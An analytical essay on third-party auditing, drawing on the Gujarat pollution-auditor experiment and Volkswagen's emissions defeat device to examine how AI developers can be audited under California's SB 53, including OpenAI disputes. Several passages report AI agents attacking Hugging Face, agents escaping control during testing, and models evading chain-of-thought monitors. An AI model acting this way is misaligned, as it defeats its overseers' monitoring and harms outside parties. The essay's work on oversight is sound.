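Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly environmental audits to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system with the board in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the results to the factory and the board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for a false report, and it could close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity.

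But a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board barely looked at them.

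The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

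Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' reports looked suspicious even before anyone checked them. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of a plant's legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and only 7% were above it.

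Only 19% of the re-measured readings fell in the range where the auditors' readings had bunched, and 59% were over the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors were making up numbers. Honest readings could also have bunched if factories had saved money by cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if the board had set the limit at a level that most factories already met. In either case, the re-measured readings should have bunched in the same place.

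The re-measurements also found more very low pollution readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently invented readings just below the limit even for clean plants, because this was cheaper than taking a sample. A reading just below the limit presumably also attracted less attention than a very low one. Similarly, some of the Zurich students falsely claimed 4 francs instead of 5.

| | Old system | New system |
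|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in that range on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit on re-measurement | 56% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

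The figures also give a rough idea of how much a pass was worth as evidence. Suppose that auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. To reach their totals, they must then also have passed about 65% of the readings over the limit under the old system, and about 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new. An old-style pass could raise a regulator's confidence that a reading was within the limit from 56% to at most 66%, while a new-style pass could raise it from 62% to as much as 92%. (These are approximations, partly because emissions can change between an audit and a re-measurement days later.)

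Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Cleaner factories, and a package that nobody can take apart

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research centre to which the economists belong, gives this as a 28% cut. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

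Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the board enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when a plant was above ten times the limit. Plants cut their pollution where an accurate report was likely to bring serious consequences. An accurate review of an AI developer may likewise change little if nobody acts on a bad result.

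The experiment cannot show which part of the new system caused its effects, because every plant under that system got all the parts together and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, auditors could still invent readings or take bribes despite the higher fee. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, even with some re-measurement. If the fixed fee were below the cost of an audit, auditors would have to skip measurements.

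The evidence about individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system just when accuracy pay began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed too. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent re-measurement at one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a check itself improved reporting. But the Gujarat results do not show that a central pool alone would make auditors honest, which is relevant to the debate over who should pay AI auditors.

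Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials have any say, and factories pay a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the 2015 guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work. In August 2025, India's national government issued rules that also assign environmental auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises these rules for letting an official's report override an auditor's if the two conflict, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing the agency that would run the scheme.

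Gujarat's reform is harder to copy in AI audits because an engineer can re-measure smoke in a day, while a reviewer may need months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to get to know a client, as in finance. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client, which random assignment was partly meant to prevent.

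### How Volkswagen's cars passed honest tests

Diesel engines tend to produce more smog-forming nitrogen oxides than petrol engines. For cars from the 2007 model year onwards, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted amount by more than 90%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, people at Volkswagen realised they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new limit and attracted enough customers, so they decided to cheat on the test.

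In the standard test, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. Its inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If the inputs matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 such cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, were sold in the United States.

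Regulators knew that carmakers might try this. The EPA had been accusing manufacturers since the 1970s of using "defeat devices", parts or software that disable emission controls, and Volkswagen was one of the first it accused, in 1973 (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Carmakers also had to test cars again after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found anything wrong with the Volkswagens. Europe relied more on government testing before sale, and its regulators missed the cheating too.

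The people who discovered the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more on the road. It paid West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW in the United States. The university's researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly country roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

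California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, then tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, and both passed. One emitted about half the limit and the other a little over a third. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when an engine normally pollutes more, while the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have made the cars cleaner on the road. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

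Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. But three were enough to raise the question of whether cars ran differently in tests, because the researchers compared each car's emissions on the road with its emissions in the laboratory. A reviewer of an AI developer could likewise compare how a safeguard works during a scheduled test with how it works on an ordinary day.

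### From an unexplained gap to proof of concealment

The road measurements didn't prove fraud, because a defective part or a programming mistake could also have caused high emissions. Volkswagen employees exploited this for over 18 months by giving regulators test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. Meanwhile, the company was improving the cheat. Its engineers believed that running for too long in test mode was damaging some cars, so in 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test. They also used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect tests. Volkswagen installed these changes in cars already on the road, and told customers and regulators that they would improve durability and emissions.

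The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. In September 2015, after they demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It later agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $4.3 billion on top of earlier settlements. It also had to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment used to catch it.

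The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) explains that to prove a car has a defeat device, an investigator must show how the car sensed that it was in normal use and how it changed its emission controls in response. High emissions on the road are only a reason to investigate. In July 2026 a London court ruled largely in favour of five other carmakers over claims that their diesels had defeat devices, although Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* reports that limited breaches and possible compensation were still under review. It can also take a long time to establish who is responsible. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reports a new attempt at a German fraud trial over the Volkswagen affair and notes that responsibility is still unsettled.

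An outsider who found that an AI developer's safeguard worked in tests but failed in ordinary use would be in the same position as the West Virginia researchers. The discrepancy would justify asking for configuration files and internal messages, but it could still be the result of an error the developer didn't know about.

### Why Gujarat's reforms would not have caught Volkswagen

California's laboratory had no financial reason to pass Volkswagen's cars. If a regulator had picked a second laboratory at random, paid it from a central pool and offered it a bonus for accuracy, that laboratory would have run the same test, measured the same clean exhaust and earned its bonus because the results matched. When a company prepares for tests, measuring again exposes it only if the company can't recognise the second measurement as a test.

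The EPA drew this conclusion within days of accusing Volkswagen. In a letter of September 25, EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect additional tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet in normal use. The agency would not describe the tests. Its official Christopher Grundler told reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America.

Secret tests would not have helped in Gujarat under the old system, because an auditor who invents readings doesn't carry out any test. But Gujarat's factories could also prepare for audits. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters or run its boiler less on the day. Factories could not prepare this way for the colleges' visits, which were unannounced.

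A reviewer of an AI developer therefore needs to be independent and to use tests that the developer cannot recognise. A reviewer who sends dangerous requests to a classifier from an account the developer knows about, or who announces which week's logs they will inspect, may see the system only at its best. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. For example, tests of Anthropic's public products would have missed the accidental classifier failure on its contractors' platforms.

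### How much inspection it takes to deter a violation

The inspection game, which Groeber and Rauhut adapted in their work on hidden violations, gives a way to calculate how often an inspector has to look. Suppose that a company gains g by breaking a rule. If an inspection catches the violation, the company loses g and also pays a fine F. An inspection takes place with probability a, and it detects an existing violation with probability β. The company's expected gain from violating is then

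g − aβ(g + F)

This falls to zero or below, so that violating no longer pays, if

a ≥ g / (β(g + F))

With g = 10, F = 1 and perfect detection, the inspector has to inspect at least 10/11 (91%) of the time. If inspections detect only half of violations, the required probability is 182%, so deterrence is impossible. The table gives the required inspection probability for larger fines.

| Fine, when g = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
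|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 100% |

Large fines can make up for rare or poor inspections, but only up to a point. In Volkswagen's case, the standard laboratory test had a close to zero chance of detecting the violation, so no realistic fine and no number of extra laboratory tests would have deterred the company. Similarly, a seemingly large fine under an AI law such as California's may deter nobody if inspections rarely detect violations.

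Gujarat illustrates how better detection can reduce the fine needed to deter violations. Every eligible plant was supposed to be audited each year, so a was roughly 1. If we take β as the chance that an auditor reported an excessive reading as excessive, it was at most about 35% under the old system and 86% under the new. With a = 1, the formula gives a minimum fine of g(1 − β)/β. That minimum falls from about 1.9 times the gain from violating under the old system to about 0.16 times under the new. The calculation assumes that the board punished every violation an auditor reported, which it did not.

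### Whether higher fines reduce violations

So far we have assumed that the inspector's behaviour is fixed, but an inspector may also respond to incentives. Tsebelis (1990) modelled crime as a game in which criminals and police react to each other, and reached the surprising conclusion that the penalty has no impact on crime.

Say that an inspection costs the inspector c, and that catching a violator is worth b to the inspector. If a share v of companies violate, an inspection catches a violator with probability vβ, so it is worthwhile only if vβb is at least c. In the game's equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, and both sides are indifferent between their options:

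a = g / (β(g + F)) and v = c / (βb)

The fine F appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If g = 10, c = 1, b = 5 and β = 1, then 20% of companies violate whatever the fine, but raising the fine from 1 to 10 cuts the inspection rate from 91% to 50%. The higher fine deters companies at first, but inspections then stop being worth their cost, so the inspector does fewer until violating is again as profitable as complying. In this model, the ways to reduce violations are to make inspections cheaper, make them better at detecting violations, or give inspectors more reason to catch violators.

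Critics have objected to several assumptions of Tsebelis's model, including that the two sides move at the same time, which means the inspector can't promise to keep inspecting once violations become rare. If a regulator can bind itself in advance, for example through a law that requires a fixed number of checks, it can set the inspection probability *a* just above the threshold and deter everyone. A higher fine then lowers that threshold, so fewer inspections are needed. In Gujarat, the researchers committed to re-measuring 20% of readings and did so. Anthropic's promise to commission a compliance review about once a year is a similar commitment, but Anthropic made it itself and can change its policy.

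Even when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives for the inspector can lead to more violations, according to *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*. An inspector who earns enough from each violator caught may prefer to inspect slightly less often than deterrence requires, in order to collect the rewards.

Another objection is that the model assumes the inspector's reward, b, doesn't depend on the violator's fine, F. If a higher fine also makes catching a violator more valuable to the inspector, for instance because the agency keeps part of the money or gains prestige from big cases, then b rises with F and violations fall. In the example above, if b doubles to 10, the share of violators drops from 20% to 10%. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread, to argue that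 the paradox disappears once the model accounts for the limited number of players.

Tsebelis's result is therefore a reason to ask what will happen to inspections when violations seem rare, but not a good reason to keep fines low. An AI regulator with a small budget may well move its staff to other work after a few years of finding few violations, however large the fines are.

### What a random sample can find

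Within a single inspection, a reviewer usually can't read every record and has to take a sample. If a fraction f of the records are violations, and the reviewer picks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

because each pick misses with probability 1 − f, and the reviewer finds nothing only if all n picks miss. If 1% of records are violations, 300 random records include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Surprisingly, this hardly depends on how many records there are in total. A sample of 300 is as good for 133 million conversations as for 100,000.

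Finding no violations in such a sample is fairly strong evidence that the violation rate is below 1%. But 1% of 133 million conversations is 1.33 million, and rarer violations need much larger samples. If the rate is 0.1%, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a violation, and it takes about 3,000 records to raise that chance to 95%. The reviewer also has to recognise the violation. If the true rate is 1% but the reviewer misses half of the violations, the effective rate is fβ = 0.5%, and 300 records give only a 78% chance of detecting one.

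The formula fails when violations are missing from the records, because f is the share of violations among the records the reviewer can sample, which may be quite different from the true share. Suppose a developer handles a million conversations and 10,000 of them break a rule. If the logs include them all, a random sample of 300 will probably contain at least one violation. If 9,900 of the 10,000 took place on a channel that keeps no logs, the logs contain only 100 violations in about 990,000 conversations, and the chance of finding one falls to 3%. If all 10,000 were unlogged, the chance is zero for a sample of any size. Because the setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' platforms also turned off logging, a reviewer who sampled the classifiers' logs would have found none of that traffic.

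Volkswagen's test records had the same defect, even though nobody had falsified the measurements. The cars violated emissions limits on the road, where no regulator was recording anything, so a reviewer could have sampled thousands of genuine laboratory results without finding a violation.

Some records were missing in Gujarat too, where about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or weren't eligible, but others probably had something to hide. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that had filed, the new system's effect on pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance, which suggests that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system had filed no audit. The researchers avoided this problem in their main results by starting from the regulator's list of plants and trying to measure pollution at every eligible one, whether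 or not it had filed.

A reviewer of an AI developer likewise needs a list of channels from a source other than the safety team's logs. Contractors' invoices and bills for computing power could show that a platform was handling millions of conversations, and the reviewer could then ask why there were no classifier records of them.

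## OpenAI and California's law on following one's own safety framework

Since January 2026, *SB 53* (2025) has allowed California to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has since accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times, relying mainly on documents that OpenAI itself published. Its accusations show how strong a case an outsider can build without access to the company.

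### What a large developer must publish and obey

The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

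The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a system card can serve as one. The report has to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk the company carried out under its framework, and their results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

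The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. As worded, this exception covers only statements. If a safeguard that the framework promises is accidentally switched off and nobody knows, the company may have broken its duty to comply, although its sincere claim that the safeguard was running may be excusable. The claim is not excusable if somebody responsible for it knew the safeguard was off. Similarly, if a company reasonably misreads its own framework, that can excuse its false statements but apparently not its failure to comply.

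Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Incident reports that the public will not see

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

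The definition of such an incident is narrow. Most of it covers events that have already caused death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may therefore not trigger a report. The reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report.

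The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly totals without names, so outsiders still won't be able to check whether a company reported a particular incident. Companies also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

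An earlier draft of the bill required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety rules, according to the California Assembly. The final law doesn't require audits, though it protects some employees who report violations. Late amendments also removed the internal risk assessments from public view, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would partly fix the problem with discovery, because companies would have to look for incidents as well as report them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that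 sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

### A fine that leaves the profit alone

The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

In the inspection game, a violator who was caught lost the gain from the violation and also paid a fine. SB 53's penalty doesn't take away the gain. Suppose that releasing a model on time instead of waiting for a safeguard is worth $50 million to a company. The penalty for one violation is at most $1 million, so the company would be at least $49 million better off for breaking its promise, even if it were certain to be caught. The state would have to count at least 50 violations to cancel the gain. The law doesn't explain how to count them,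 so a safeguard missing for 100 days might be one violation or 100. A company would probably fear the bad publicity and possible lawsuits more than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act also applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The main difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois has gone further and will require independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

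### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. They apply when a company uses a model internally on a large scale, before or apart from any public release.

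OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI had already addressed the wording in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). There it conceded that the framework is "ambiguous" and could seem to require safeguards "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only for a model that has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

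If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its framework. The company was already using the model internally, and it wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where it argues that its protections are sufficient. The monitoring checked the model's actions after the fact, so it couldn't stop a harmful one. OpenAI might answer that it had treated the model as High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. But it also wrote in the system card that this treatment activated the associated safeguards, which it called a necessary precaution. OpenAI could also argue that its internal use was not large-scale. The system card doesn't give the number of employees using the model, though it describes a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through standard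 tools.

On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence of this, but also that it had no robust tests or threshold for the ability and relied on substitutes. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI said its performance on these suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of planning long attacks. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model didn't show long-range autonomy.

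OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. It had no robust test for autonomy, so if it had applied the same rule there, it might well have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model would need to work unsupervised for a long time, as well as break into systems, to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. But the law is about whether the company followed the rule it had published, not what the rule should be. OpenAI published its interpretation on the same day it released the model that relied on it, saying it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, reviewed the documents and found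 no ambiguity.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem, because SB 53 allowed it to narrow the clause before the release and publish a justification. Its failure to use such an easy legal option is consistent with an honest oversight. But OpenAI may also have noticed the problem and been reluctant to announce weaker safeguards just as its models were becoming more dangerous. Dated drafts or minutes from before February could help decide between these explanations, but outsiders don't have them.

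In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which revived the dispute. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The attack is evidence that the danger those safeguards address is real, but it involved later models, so it is only weak evidence about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

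### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the company's safety framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the three major models it had released since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' system cards don't mention the tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer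 document explained how its practices align with regulations. This reply doesn't establish whether OpenAI had assigned tiers internally.

Whether the omission breaks the law depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI committed to less than publishing a tier for each model in each category. It writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

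Other passages are firmer. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also says that models are evaluated before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier, and that its transparency reports document the results of its risk assessments. SB 53 separately requires a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the framework. So if OpenAI assessed a new model for loss of control under this framework, it should have published a summary. If it did not, it seems not to have done what it described.

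For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be little more than a missing label, because the definition of tier 2 is almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's definition of High capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest cybersecurity level, so readers can guess that it would be in tier 3. The gap is more serious for loss of control, a risk that the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI could reply that it covers part of this risk by testing whether models can improve themselves.

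OpenAI has published some evidence about loss of control without saying which tier it implies. A tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. An outsider could reasonably argue that Astra belongs in tier 2, but would need to know how many kinds of detection it could evade and how reliably.

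| Question | What public documents show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity? | Yes | Already settled |
| Were its internal safeguards against misalignment sufficient? | OpenAI called its monitoring inadequate for a Safeguards Report | A full list of internal controls and tests of them |
| What did OpenAI mean by the disputed clause before the release? | Only the explanation published with the model | Earlier drafts, minutes and messages |
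| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | Mixed results from substitute tests | Better tests and the Safety Advisory Group's records |
| Did the system cards for the three later models give risk tiers? | No | Already settled |
| Did OpenAI assign tiers to them internally? | Unknown | Its risk assessments and its confidential summaries to the state |

Both allegations are about what published rules mean, and the Midas Project could make them because OpenAI was fairly open. A developer that had written nothing about its monitoring would have been harder to accuse. Neither allegation depends on OpenAI having hidden anything, although internal records could still reveal concealment.

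### California's investigation and lawsuit

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August it announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

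On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it controlled experimental models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

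These claims overlap with SB 53's concerns but do not depend on what a company chose to put in its framework. The remedies are also broader. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A fine under SB 53 does not take away those profits. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

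Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalty, so they have to sue under other laws. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Both cases were only weeks old at the start of December, and their allegations have not been proved.

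### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own rules, so a company with stricter rules is more likely to be penalised. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five such promises, it is 23%. The company's lawyers could reduce the risk by deleting promises or qualifying them with "where appropriate", without making any model safer.

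OpenAI's two documents give this objection some support. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. By naming the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, OpenAI may have placed its more ambitious promises outside the duty to comply. A court might disagree, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

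The softer language may have other causes. The newer framework also has to serve as a summary for European regulators, and methods for measuring manipulation and loss of control are immature. OpenAI used vague phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" before SB 53 existed, so the law can't have caused all of them. Counting the promises that an outsider could check in many companies' frameworks, before and after the law, would give better evidence than OpenAI's case alone.

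SB 53 limits the advantage of a vague framework in some ways. A company that weakens its framework must publish and justify the change, so rivals, journalists and customers can see what it did. The ban on misleading statements covers everything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, including claims made outside its framework. A vague framework also offers little protection against a public nuisance claim, because such a claim concerns the danger a company creates for others.

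These limits don't set a minimum standard. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law asks a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that developers shouldn't grade their own compliance, and complains that they also write the standards. Lawmakers could require a few specific practices, such as keeping logs of every channel on which a safeguard should run, and leave the rest to companies. An accidental lapse in one of those practices would then be a violation for every developer, and no developer could avoid it by deleting a promise.

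### What public scorecards measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting on their systems' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed scoring system and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

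A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company leaves its weights unprotected. A company with excellent security may say little about it to avoid helping attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of companies protect their weights well, and that 70% of those publish nothing about it, compared with 95% of the companies that protect them badly. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Finding nothing lowers the chance that a company protects its weights well from 80% to about 75%, a much smaller drop than readers might infer from a score of zero.

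High scores have the opposite weakness, because they partly reward publishing. A company can earn credit for describing a safeguard that isn't running. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, listed classifiers that were off on its contractors' platforms. Scores are more useful for commitments to publish something, because not publishing is a breach. OpenAI's missing risk tiers come close to this kind of case, so the Midas Project could make a stronger case about them than about the company's internal safeguards.

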